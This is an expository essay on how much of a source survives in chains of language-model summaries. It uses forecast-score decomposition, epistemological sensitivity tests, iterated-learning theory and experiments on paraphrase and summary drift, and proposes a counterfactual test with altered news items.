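Meteorologists have long judged forecasts on these two qualities separately. Suppose storms stop a ferry on 30 percent of days, and each evening a harbour office states the probability that a storm will stop it the next day. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the ferry stops and 0 if it sails. Lower scores are better.

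Murphy showed in 1973 that the score is made up of three parts. Let the office use a few fixed probabilities $P_k$, each on a share $w_k$ of days. Let $o_k$ be how often the ferry actually stops on those days, and $\bar o$ how often it stops overall. Then

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(P_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

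Despite its name, the reliability term measures error. It is zero if, for each forecast probability, the ferry stops exactly that often. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the days when the ferry is likely to stop from the rest. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

If the ferry stops on 30 percent of days, an office that forecasts 30 percent every evening is perfectly reliable but has no resolution. It scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A second office forecasts 60 percent on two days in five and 10 percent on the others, and the ferry stops at those rates. This office is just as reliable, but only its forecasts can help a passenger decide which day to travel. Its resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, so it scores 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

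Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's original and makes the terms easier to interpret. It recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of the event when that probability was stated. Reliability is the improvement in score from recalibration, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate.

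Suppose the better office mixes up its labels and announces 10 percent on the stormy days and 60 percent on the calm ones. Its score rises to 0.40, but its resolution is still 0.06, and swapping the labels back restores the score of 0.15. Relabelling can't help the office that always says 30 percent. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, make the general point that statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. In the same way, reversing the code corrects the clerk who has it backwards but does not help the clerk who draws lots.

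*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score, meaning any score that forecasters optimise on average by stating the probabilities they believe. It also proves that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves resolution. For the proper score $-\log p$, the penalty used in training language models, resolution equals the mutual information between the forecast and the outcome. By that measure, the better harbour office's forecasts contain 24 percent of the information that a perfect forecast would.

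However, reliability requires more than matching the world's overall frequencies. An office that announced "certain to stop" on a random 30 percent of evenings and "certain to sail" on the others would get the overall frequency right but score 0.42, twice as bad as always saying 30 percent. The randomly drawn ages on the gravestones have the same fault. They are right as a collection, but each implies far more certainty about the man's age than is justified. After ten replacements, the men whose stones carry the age 40 lived to 71.2 on average.

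Siegert also shows that a forecast's resolution depends on the reference it is compared with. He scored forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, using a measure for continuous quantities that is expressed in degrees. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run spread of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees relative to a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature, which partly accounted for the upward trend. He recommends using a skilful reference to avoid overestimating what a forecast adds.

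General expectations raise the same difficulty. "A ferry ran aground, but no one was hurt" seems informative about the *Maren* when compared with an average news item, but adds nothing to an average report of a ferry grounding. An experimenter who asks what a summary took from its source should therefore compare it with the best-informed expectation the model could have formed without the source, and state that expectation.

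### Would a different source have changed the summary?

Mutual information is an average over many possible sources, but a person reading one summary usually wants to know whether a particular clause would have been there if the source had been different. The experimenter can check this with the earlier test, which adds two broken legs to the news item and reruns the chain with everything else unchanged. If the model samples its output, the experimenter has to run each version many times and compare how often the clause appears.

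The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar test for knowledge in 1981. Philosophers had found that a true and well-supported belief can still be right by luck, and he wanted to exclude such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. For example, a traveller in a desert sees a mirage and believes there is water ahead. By chance there is, but she would have believed it even if there had been none, so her belief is not sensitive.

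A legal puzzle shows why sensitivity differs from being probably right. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a case in which a bus causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts will generally rely on the witness but not on the share of buses, although the probability of a mistake is the same.

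Enoch and colleagues find the same pattern in beliefs about lotteries. A woman holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and concludes from the odds alone that it has lost. Most people would deny that she knows this. A man checks his ticket against the winning numbers in a newspaper and concludes that it has lost. Most people would agree that he knows this, even though, allowing for misprints, the chance that his ticket won is also one in a million. The newspaper would probably have printed different numbers if his ticket had won, but the odds would have been the same even if hers had won.

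In the earlier comparison, the clerk who read the messages was also right more often than the one who ignored them, so accuracy alone might have explained the preference for reading. The bus and lottery examples remove that difference. Even when a general expectation and a summary of the source are equally likely to be true, only the summary would have changed if the facts had been different. Enoch and colleagues, who don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, defend the law's suspicion of statistics by the incentives it creates. Their argument uses the same kind of counterfactual, since a driver who takes more care does not change how many buses the company owns.

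Nozick also required that if the belief were still true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still hold it. Summaries need a similar condition. A word-for-word copy of the news item changes whenever the source does, so it passes any test that requires only that, but it is not an abstraction. A good abstraction would stay the same if a reporter described the same accident in other words. It should change when the facts that matter for its purpose change, and only then.

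#### Objections to sensitivity

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main reason. George can see his hands, and if he had lost them he would not believe he had them, so his belief passes the sensitivity test. But if a demon had taken his hands and deceived him about it, he would still believe that no demon had done so, and this belief fails the test. The test therefore has the absurd result that George can know he has hands but can't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon.

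This objection is about what counts as knowledge, but the test for summaries measures only what an output depends on. The experimenter also chooses which changes to make to the source and can exclude any that involve demons.

Another of the objections does carry over, which is that adding a detail to a belief can make it sensitive. Saul Kripke imagined a county full of fake barns, where the fakes are all green and the real barns are all red. Henry looks at a real barn. Under suitable assumptions, his belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because no fake could have produced it, but his belief that he sees a barn isn't, because a green fake would have produced that too.

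The same thing can happen with "The *Maren* ran aground, but no one was hurt." Renaming the ship in the source changes the sentence, so a test that checked only for a change of wording would count the whole sentence as dependent on the source, including the claim that no one was hurt. The experimenter has to test each claim by changing the fact it is about.

Many of the philosophers who gave up sensitivity turned to safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. A defender of the learned-prior argument might prefer that standard, but a sentence can meet it without depending on the source. Suppose the ferries in a sheltered fjord move so slowly that a grounding could hardly hurt anyone. "No one was hurt" then meets the standard for any grounding there, which is enough for a reader who wants only true sentences about the fjord. But it does so because the ferries are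 slow, and it would do so even if the model had never seen the item it was summarizing.

### When a source selects one of several endpoints

A greedy chain may have many fixed points, and the source then determines which one it reaches. Suppose a model has eight, all stock sentences such as "A ferry ran aground, but no one was hurt" and "The central bank left interest rates unchanged." Their wording still comes entirely from the model's expectations, since it could have written any of them without a source if asked for a typical news summary.

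Mutual information measures how much this choice can convey. It equals the uncertainty about the endpoint before anyone knows the source, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With eight endpoints it is at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and it reaches 3 only if all eight are equally common and the source fully determines the endpoint. If 65 percent of sources lead to one endpoint and 5 percent lead to each of the other seven, the maximum is 1.9 bits. For comparison, specifying the exact number of passengers on a ferry takes 6 bits if every number from 1 to 64 is equally likely.

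A single endpoint of this kind can be part abstraction and part general expectation. "A ferry ran aground" depends on the source, since an item about a central bank would have led to a different endpoint. But "no one was hurt" may appear whenever the item is about a grounding, whatever the source says about injuries.

Even the full 3 bits may be useless. The model might sort its sources by whether they open with a date or a place name, and send each sort to its own group of endpoints. An observer could then learn from the endpoint how the source opens, but nothing about the accident. This is why the definition of a source-specific abstraction refers to a relevantly different source. Relevance depends on what the summary is for, and information theory does not define it.

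### When the general expectation is true of the source

Most ferry groundings are harmless, so the general expectation is usually correct. If a man died at 75, the expected age on his gravestone is still 75 after every replacement. An experimenter who compared the average age with the original might conclude that the masons had preserved it, although the same procedure changes an age of 40 to an average of 71.2.

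Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, has the same structure. Somebody looks at a clock at noon and it shows noon, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Checking the clock at noon wouldn't reveal the fault, but checking it again at three o'clock would. Similarly, checking a summary against a typical source cannot show whether the model used the source, so the experimenter has to try an unusual one.

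A typical source also has less information to lose. If one grounding in five injures somebody, the news that nobody was hurt carries $-\log_2 0.8$, or 0.32 bits, and the news that somebody was hurt carries 2.32 bits. A chain that replaces every report with the general expectation therefore discards roughly seven times as much information about an accident with injuries as about a harmless one.

Still, "nothing unusual happened" can be a finding. If a doctor examines the passengers of the *Maren* and reports that they are all well, their families learn something, even though the families would have expected it. Likewise, if a summary omits injuries because the model read that everybody was well, it preserves a fact about this source.

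### When the model has memorised the text

Particular names and dates in a summary of an accident don't prove that the model took them from the source. A general expectation about accidents wouldn't supply them, but the model may have seen a famous text so often in training that it can reproduce the details without reading it.

A chain of summaries might start with an old newspaper report of the sinking of the *Titanic*. One round shortens it to "The *Titanic* sank after hitting an iceberg." A later round produces "The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, on its first voyage, after hitting an iceberg." The text the model had just read didn't include the date or the first voyage, so those details must have come from the model's weights.

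This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. The ship's name already identified the event, and the model added details from its prior, as a reader could from an encyclopaedia. If the source was one of a thousand equally likely famous texts, identifying it takes about 10 bits, which the name alone provides. Restoring more details doesn't increase that total.

To test whether the model took the iceberg from the report or from its training, the experimenter can alter the report so that the ship hits a drifting wreck. If the summaries still mention an iceberg, the detail is specific and historically correct, but it does not depend on the source. This is consistent with the 10 bits, because mutual information is always relative to a collection of sources. In genuine reports, the name and the iceberg occur together, so either helps to identify the text. Distinguishing their effects requires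 a collection that includes altered reports.

The counterfactual is ambiguous here. If the *Titanic* had hit a drifting wreck, newspapers and history books would have reported that, and a model trained on them would have learned it. In that sense the model's memory depends on the event, but changing only the text in the prompt would not have changed that memory.

Nozick dealt with a similar ambiguity by tying his condition to a method. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person knows something by a method only if that method would not have led her to believe it had it been false. Reading the report and recalling the event are different methods. The definition of a source-specific abstraction refers to reading, so the weights must stay fixed when the source changes. Otherwise every accurate memory would count as a summary of whatever text prompted it.

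### Chains that keep receiving news of the world

In all these examples, information about the world reaches the chain only through the source and the learners' priors. But a speaker who learns a language from the previous generation also sees the things people talk about. A reader of the ferry messages would have a similar check on them if she could telephone the harbour.

Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, worked out how this affects the theorem of Griffiths and Kalish. In their model, each learner sees a set of events $x$ and the words $y$ that the previous learner used for them, infers a language $h$, and then describes new events for the next learner. The events come from the world, with probabilities $Q(x)$.

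Griffiths and Kalish assume that a language has no bearing on which events are likely, so seeing events without words gives a learner no reason to prefer one language to another. Perfors and Navarro drop that assumption. If a language suits some worlds better than others, the events alone are evidence about it, and $P(h\mid x)$ differs from the prior $P(h)$. The chain then settles approximately into

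$$\pi(h)=\sum_x P(h\mid x)\,Q(x),$$

which is the average, over everything the world might show a learner, of what the learner would believe after seeing it.

The proof resembles the one for the original theorem. The probability that a learner who follows one with language $h$ adopts $h'$ is

$$P(h'\mid h)=\sum_x\sum_y P(h'\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x,h)\,Q(x).$$

Suppose the languages already follow $\pi(h)$. Perfors and Navarro then assume that the events any one learner sees are representative, so that learner's $P(h\mid x)$ is close to the average $\pi(h)$. If we replace $\pi(h)$ with $P(h\mid x)$, summing over $h$ gives $P(y\mid x)$, and summing over $y$ then gives $\sum_x P(h'\mid x)\,Q(x)$, which is $\pi(h')$ again.

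Suppose one dialect leads its learners to expect injuries in 20 percent of groundings and another in 50 percent. If learners have no prior preference between the dialects and never see a grounding, each dialect prevails half the time. If each learner sees ten groundings in a world where 20 percent injure somebody, then by the formula the first dialect, which fits that world, prevails 79 percent of the time. With a hundred groundings each, it would almost always prevail.

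Perfors and Navarro consider their assumption relatively weak, but it holds poorly with ten groundings. A learner who sees no injuries gives the better-fitting dialect a probability of 99 percent, and one who sees four accidents with injuries gives it 30 percent. Neither is close to the average of 79 percent, so the formula is only a rough guide here. The assumption is safer when learners see so much that their samples all support the same conclusion. It is also safe when they see nothing, in which case the formula gives the prior.

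#### An experiment with squares

Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that varied in size and in shade, from black to white. In the control version, both varied in six even steps. The size version had a gap between the three smaller sizes and the three larger ones, and the colour version had a gap between the three darker shades and the three lighter ones. The first person in each chain learned invented three-letter words, assigned to the squares at random. Each person trained on half of the squares and then typed a word for all 36, and those answers became the language the next person learned.

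After 20 people, the languages' words mostly separated small squares from large ones in the size version and dark squares from light ones in the colour version. The adjusted Rand index is 1 when two groupings of the squares are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

| Version | Agreement with a division by size | Agreement with a division by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.02 | 0.06 |
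| Size gap | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Colour gap | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Each version had only two chains, and the effect was weaker in one colour chain than in the other. Perfors and Navarro describe the results as preliminary. Their journal version, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2014), has a more cautious title.

The result doesn't refute earlier experiments in which chains drifted towards people's biases. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky trace such work to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people reconstruct something from memory and gave each reconstruction to the next person. He concluded that the reproductions fit people's biases better as the chain went on. Perfors and Navarro point out that the modern experiments they review, including the one by Kalish and colleagues, never varied how often different things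 appeared. The experimenters could therefore easily have missed any influence of the world.

The formula for $\pi(h)$ contains the prior and the world but not the data that the first learner received. Fresh input can therefore make the endpoints match the world better while leaving them independent of the source. The experiment with squares didn't test that independence, because every chain began with random words. Perfors and Navarro suggest testing it by starting with a language that divides the squares by size and giving it to people whose squares have a gap in colour.

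The chain keeps depending on the source only if the fresh input in each round is the source itself. If the same $x$ appears in every round, the average in the formula has only one term, and the chain settles into $P(h\mid x)$, which is what a learner would believe after seeing that source. A model that rereads the original news item each time it revises its summary is in roughly this position, although it may not combine the item with its current summary as Bayes' rule requires.

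Treating everything learners have seen of the world as part of their prior may seem simpler, and it would bring back the original theorem. Perfors and Navarro reject this for people, because the theorem requires all learners to have the same prior and no two people have seen exactly the same things. A language model's chain does meet that requirement, so its prior can include whatever the model learned about the world before training stopped. To keep up with later changes in the injury rate, an experimenter would have to add new accident reports in every round. Even if the endpoint then followed the new rate closely, it wouldn't show whether anyone was hurt on the *Maren*.

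## How much of a source survives in language-model summaries

The learned-prior argument assumes that the endpoint of a chain depends mainly on the model's prior. Griffiths and Kalish proved this for idealised learners, but for language models it has to be tested by experiment. The results depend on the model's task in each round and on what the experimenter measures. For example, a chain can lose a text's tone and still keep its subject after fifty rounds.

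### Tone and content after fifty rounds

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rounds with six models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. They started from 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. In some chains, they told the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In others, they told it to write a new text inspired by the old one, or to continue the old text and output only the continuation.

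They measured how rude each text was (its toxicity), how positive its wording was, how hard it was to read, and how long it was. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 rounds from the value in the starting text:

$$x_{50}=a+s\,x_0.$$

The slope $s$ is the share of the difference between two starting texts that remains at the end. Suppose one text requires 8 years of schooling and another 18, and their chains end at 11 and 13 years. The difference has shrunk from 10 years to 2, so $s$ is 0.2. If every further 50 rounds had the same effect, both chains would approach $a/(1-s)$, which is 11.75 years here. Perez and colleagues call this value the position of an attractor, and $1-s$ its strength. By the same measure, the masons who draw ages at random for their gravestones produce an attractor with a strength of 0.89 after ten replacements.

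Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, although this requires only that differences shrink at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, attractors were about 0.14 stronger for taking inspiration from a text than for rephrasing it, and about 0.32 stronger for continuing it than for rephrasing it. In another experiment, Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors were stronger when the model had more freedom, for every property except length.

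Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. But in the rephrasing chains, cheerful and gloomy texts stayed about as far apart in positivity as they started.

None of these properties shows whether the content survived, since two texts about different things can be equally polite. In one published example, GPT-3.5 rephrased an angry message 50 times. The message was from a Vietnam veteran to somebody who had falsely accused him of lying and sneered at his service. The final version still mentioned the false accusation, the ignored evidence and the disrespectful comments about Vietnam, but the worst insults were gone. It also announced the end of a friendship, although the veteran had written that the other person was no friend of his.

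When GPT-3.5 continued the same message, the chain ended in a loving farewell to a dead friend, and when it took inspiration from the message, the chain ended in advice about forming genuine relationships. Both endings are about friendship, but a reader could not tell from them that the chains began with a quarrel about Vietnam. The quarrel was lost partly because the instructions did not require the model to keep the content. Rephrasing, the closest of the three tasks to summarising, kept most of the veteran's complaint.

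The attractors also differed between models. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o-mini. When Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned versions had a stronger attractor for toxicity and settled on shorter, more difficult texts. So some of what the endpoints share comes from later training rather than from regularities the models learned about the world.

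An endpoint can also have little to do with either the source or the world. Mistral 7B, continuing its own text, was writing posts about making the Chinese board game xiangqi accessible to disabled players. In round 14, the number of hashtags in a post jumped from 12 to 283, and nothing in people's use of hashtags would lead anyone to expect that many. By round 45, the output was almost entirely hashtags about inclusive design, with a short slogan after each.

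### Different sentences, different cycles

When a model repeatedly paraphrases a text, the text may settle into a stable form, either because the model writes that form whatever it reads or because each source leads to its own stable form. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the second explanation in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input.

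Most chains fell into a cycle of two, in which each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds before. Wang and colleagues measured this as 1 minus the average difference in characters between such pairs, so a perfect cycle scores 1. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, and Llama 3 70B, whose cycles were relatively weak, scored 0.60.

One source sentence described the filibuster, a procedure for delaying votes in the US Senate, as a way to prevent 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o-mini was switching between calling it a "safeguard" that stops the majority from "dominating the minority" and a "protection" that stops it from "overpowering the minority". The model had replaced most of the wording but kept the references to the filibuster and the 51 senators.

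Wang and colleagues also compared each paraphrase's meaning with its source's, using numerical representations of the sentences. For most models, the similarity dropped in the first round and then changed little. If the thousand sentences, which covered different subjects, had been converging on one endpoint, the similarity would have kept falling. The source therefore seems to determine which cycle a chain enters, and the model the phrasing within it. But the measure is probably too coarse to show whether two very similar sources merge, such as reports of a ferry grounding that differ only in whether anyone broke a leg.

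The cycles persisted when four models took turns in one chain. Llama 3 8B also gave steadily higher probabilities to other models' paraphrases as their chains went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that different models move towards similar, statistically favoured phrasing. This supports the suspicion that two models' outputs may match because the models share a prior. However, two models can phrase a sentence about the filibuster in the same way while both still depend on the source for its subject.

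In another test, Wang and colleagues altered 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms barely weakened the cycles, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Synonyms should barely affect a good abstraction either. But a chain that undoes a change of wording might also undo a change of fact, which they did not test.

Geng and colleagues tested whether chains of repeated rephrasing settle. They had four models rephrase 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news articles for 50 rounds. With greedy decoding, the chains usually settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few rounds. With sampling, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. In a 500-round run with GPT-4o-mini, 66 to 76 percent of chains, depending on the type of text, still produced at least one new sentence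 in the last 50 rounds.

Geng and colleagues estimated how likely each chain was to move from one sentence to another, and concluded that the chains had not reached a stationary distribution even after 500 rounds. The convergence theorem describes a chain's long-run behavior, and sampled text may take longer to converge than any experiment lasts. But the wording can change without the content changing, so a chain could keep rearranging a sentence about a ferry long after the sentence's claim had stopped changing.

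The study did not directly compare the endpoints of different sources, but its examples show how a model can add claims while rephrasing. Under sampling, Llama 3.1 8B started with "We begin with a prologue." After 50 rounds, the sentence had grown to 36 words and said that the prologue offers background information, establishes the setting and lays a solid foundation for later events. Most prologues do something like this, but nothing in the source indicates that this one does. Like "no one was hurt" in the summary of the *Maren*, the addition is a reasonable expectation about the kind of thing the source describes. With the same settings, Qwen2.5-7B only switched between "begin" and "start", so a model can rephrase this sentence repeatedly without adding such claims.

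Geng and colleagues also ran chains of whole paragraphs with GPT-4o-mini. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred exactly, but single sentences often did. "Sue now has two children and is expecting a third" appeared 46 times in 50 rounds. Sue's third child would not come from a general expectation about stories, so a sentence's wording can evidently be very stable even when its content comes from the source.

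When models repeatedly rephrase a text, the prior mostly does not determine the content they end up with, though it partly determines the tone and phrasing. This does not settle the question for summarising, because none of these chains repeatedly shortened a text. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to a model's ability to turn a paraphrase back into something close to the original. A summary cannot be reversed this way because it leaves out details. A model that reads "A ferry ran aground" cannot recover the gull's nest, so a chain of summaries has more opportunities to lose its source than a chain of paraphrases.

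### True statements that are missing from the source

A summariser can add a true statement that its source neither contains nor implies. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call this a factual hallucination. For 500 BBC articles, they had people check one-sentence summaries written by four computer systems and by the BBC's journalists. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained something the article did not support.

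One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system called Khan a former mayor, which distorts the article. Another, based on an early GPT model, correctly placed the election in 2016, although the article did not give the year. The same sentence attributed the campaign to "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone which of the two additions to trust.

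Maynez and colleagues argue that additions of this kind are acceptable if they are correct and improve the summary. This is a practical version of the strong conclusion that true information is equally good wherever it comes from. But over 90 percent of the additions in their sample were wrong.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a more even split. They examined 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a model fine-tuned on BBC articles. The articles supported 68 percent of these details. Another 15.5 percent were absent from the article but true, and 14.8 percent were absent and either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 2 percent were in the article but used incorrectly in the summary.

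The two studies may have reached different results partly because they counted differently. Maynez and colleagues judged whether a summary as a whole was factual, so one invented MP could make it count as non-factual even if it also gave a correct year. Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately. They also tested BART, a stronger system than those in the earlier study. Both studies used small models trained for one kind of summary, so their figures aren't estimates of the rates for current chatbots.

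Cao and colleagues tried to tell true additions from false ones by comparing probabilities with and without the source. Let $e$ be a detail in the summary, $c$ the rest of the summary and $S$ the source. They hid the detail and calculated

$$p_{\text{prior}}=P(e\mid c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{posterior}}=P(e\mid c,S).$$

One model predicted a detail missing from a summary using only the rest of the summary, and another also used the article. False additions tended to have low probabilities under both models. A simple classifier used the two probabilities, and whether the detail appeared in the article, to compare each detail with the 20 most similar labelled examples. It correctly classified details as true or false in 91 percent of cases, but in only about 86 percent without the probability from the model that used the article.

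Comparing a detail's probability with and without the source only partly separates the source's contribution from the prior's. An article about refugees quoted a "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gave neither his office nor his first name, but reading it makes both more probable, because the surname and the subject identify the man. A higher probability with the source than without it therefore shows that the detail depends on the source, but not that the source contained it. The same thing happens when the name *Titanic* leads a model to add the year of the sinking.

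The comparison can also understate how much a summary depends on its source. BART wrote the rest of the summary with the article as input, so the model without the article still receives information from it. If the surrounding sentence contains "Jean-Claude Juncker", his office is easy to predict, and the article adds little. To measure what the model would predict without this source, an experimenter would also have to remove the rest of the summary.

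Cao and colleagues investigated where BART had learned the true details it added to summaries. They trained a second comparison model on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Many of the added details had a high probability under the BBC-trained model and a low probability under the CNN/*Daily Mail* model. For details with a particularly large gap between the two probabilities, they looked at the ten most similar training articles from each collection. Such a detail appeared an average of 2.2 times in the BBC articles and 0.8 times in the others. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to have come from the BBC training set rather than from the far larger body of text BART was trained on earlier.

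BART may also have learned to add facts from that training set. Its reference summaries are introductory sentences by BBC journalists, and Maynez and colleagues note that these often contain true information missing from the article below them. Such additions do reflect the world, as the learned-prior argument holds. But what BART added depended on which events one newsroom had covered, and its tendency to add facts probably came from how that newsroom opens its articles.

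Cao and colleagues trained a summariser with a penalty for details that their classifier labelled false. The share of details labelled true rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent. The share labelled true but missing from the source also rose, from 21.4 to 24.0 percent. They used the same classifier for the penalty and the evaluation, so the improvement may look larger than it is. Still, penalising false details does not necessarily limit a model's summaries to details from the source.

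### Scientific findings without their limits

A summary can also depart from its source by leaving something out. Suppose a trial finds that a tablet prevented seasickness in most of 60 adults on one ferry route last summer. The summary "The tablet prevents seasickness" extends this finding to children, winter storms and every other route, even though it adds no name or number.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

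These percentages measure departures from the source, not false statements. If the tablet does work on every route, the broad claim is true even though the trial didn't establish it. A defender of the learned-prior argument could say that a model with good general knowledge of medicine may sometimes be right to generalise. But a doctor who reads the summary needs to know what the trial found, and the summary doesn't show whether anyone tested the tablet on children.

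The cause is also uncertain. A model may write broad claims because its training text is full of them, which would be an effect of the prior. It may also drop "in adults" because a summary has to be short and the qualification seems less important than the result. That judgment of importance still depends on the prior in the broad sense, but the model can make it without expecting the tablet to work for children.

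When a summary is itself summarised, the model can only guess at any qualification the earlier summary dropped. If each round had a 26 percent chance of overgeneralising, 41 percent of chains would still have the original limits after three rounds. At 73 percent, only 2 percent would. Real chains may do better, because a qualification that survives the first round may be one the model tends to keep. The study recommends lower temperatures, which would make summaries more consistent but would not help where the most probable summary is itself too broad.

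### A claim that the model would not expect

The hardest case for a summariser is a source that conflicts with what its training leads it to expect. Wang and colleagues published one chain with a mild conflict of this kind. According to its source, a paragraph praising Australia, immigration has made the country's shopping areas diverse, and goods once imported are now "made right here on our shores".

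In the first paraphrase, products from around the globe are "available right here in Australia". Two rounds later, the shopping areas are full of "international products". The source's claim about local manufacturing has become a claim about imports, which is what most people would expect to read about shops in a multicultural city. The original writer may have put the point badly, and the model may have guessed at the meaning. Either way, someone who read only the later versions wouldn't know that the source had claimed something else.

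By the third round, the paragraph's phrase "the best country in the world" had weakened to "one of the finest places in the world". But the Australian idea of a "fair go", meaning that everyone deserves a chance, was still there after seven rounds, including its quotation marks.

The claim about manufacturing disappeared in the first round, and the next six rounds kept its replacement. This fits the overall pattern in the study, where similarity to the source fell mainly in the first round. The prior gradually replaces the source in the convergence theorem, but in a real chain much of the loss may happen when the model first reads a text that somebody else wrote, after which it mostly preserves its own version. Comparing only the second round with the last would miss this loss.

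The researchers chose this chain to illustrate their cycles, so it does not show how often models replace unexpected claims. Estimating that would require many sources with known alterations and a record of what the model writes without any source.

### A test with three starting points

Anyone with access to a model can run such a test by putting three versions of the starting text through the same chain, with the same model, prompt, decoding settings and number of rounds.

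For the *Maren*, the first version is the original news item. The second is identical except that two passengers break their legs while wading ashore. For the third, the experimenter gives the model no item, asks it to write one of the same length about a ferry that runs aground, and starts the chain with the result. Having the model write an item is better than asking it how often groundings injure people, because its answer may be correct even if its summaries end with a stock phrase.

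The experimenter runs each version many times and counts how many endpoints contain the claim that nobody was hurt. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the main patterns.

| Original item | Item with broken legs | No item | What the pattern would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 30% | The claim follows the source, which moves it away from the general expectation in both directions. |
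| 80% | 80% | 80% | The claim is a general expectation, and the injuries make no difference. |
| 80% | 5% | 80% | The model uses a report of injuries, but fills in its general expectation when the item does not mention any. |
| 80% | 40% | 80% | The source has some effect, but the general expectation often overrides it. |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | Something else in the item leads to the claim, such as the calm phrase "waded ashore" or a real event that the model remembers. |
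| 0% | 0% | 80% | The item leads the chain away from the subject of injuries, whether or not there were any. |

An experimenter who ran only the original item would see 80 percent in four of the six rows and could not tell those rows apart. The second, third and fourth rows would look identical without the altered version, and the second and fifth would look identical without the version that has no item. If the original and altered items are equally likely to start the chain, the mutual information between the claim and the starting item is 0.48 bits in the third row, 0.12 in the fourth and zero in the second.

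Details such as Juncker's office most likely belong in the fifth row. If an experimenter changed his job in the article and the summary still called him President of the European Commission, the article would have supplied only his identity, not his office. Without any article, the model would almost never mention him.

With 50 runs of each version, the difference between two shares near one half has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs, the standard error is 5 points. With greedy decoding, repeating a run adds no information. The experimenter can instead reword each item in 50 ways without changing its facts, which also tests whether wording affects the endpoint.

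In the version without a news item, the instruction should name only the type of event. If the instruction asks for any news item, everything in the summary of the *Maren* will seem to come from the source, but if it says that a ferry ran onto a sandbank and everybody waded ashore, it already contains half of the item.

Counting the claims after every round, not only at the end, also helps show when they were lost. If the first summaries mention the broken legs and the last ones do not, the chain lost them gradually. If no summary mentions them, the model dropped them in the first round. Because a model's attention to a passage can depend on where the passage appears, the added injuries should be placed in different positions across runs.

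One altered fact is not enough to judge a whole summary, since a chain of summaries may keep the cause of an accident and lose its consequences. The alterations should also vary in how surprising they are. Broken legs are an ordinary result of a shipping accident, so a model may be more likely to keep them than a report that the sandbank was in the middle of a deep ocean. Leaving out an altered fact isn't always an error, since the model may have treated it as a misprint and corrected it.

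Endpoints that omit injuries should be counted separately from those that deny them. A summary of one short sentence could reasonably leave out two broken legs, but writing "no one was hurt" contradicts the source.

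## Why the difference matters for interpretability

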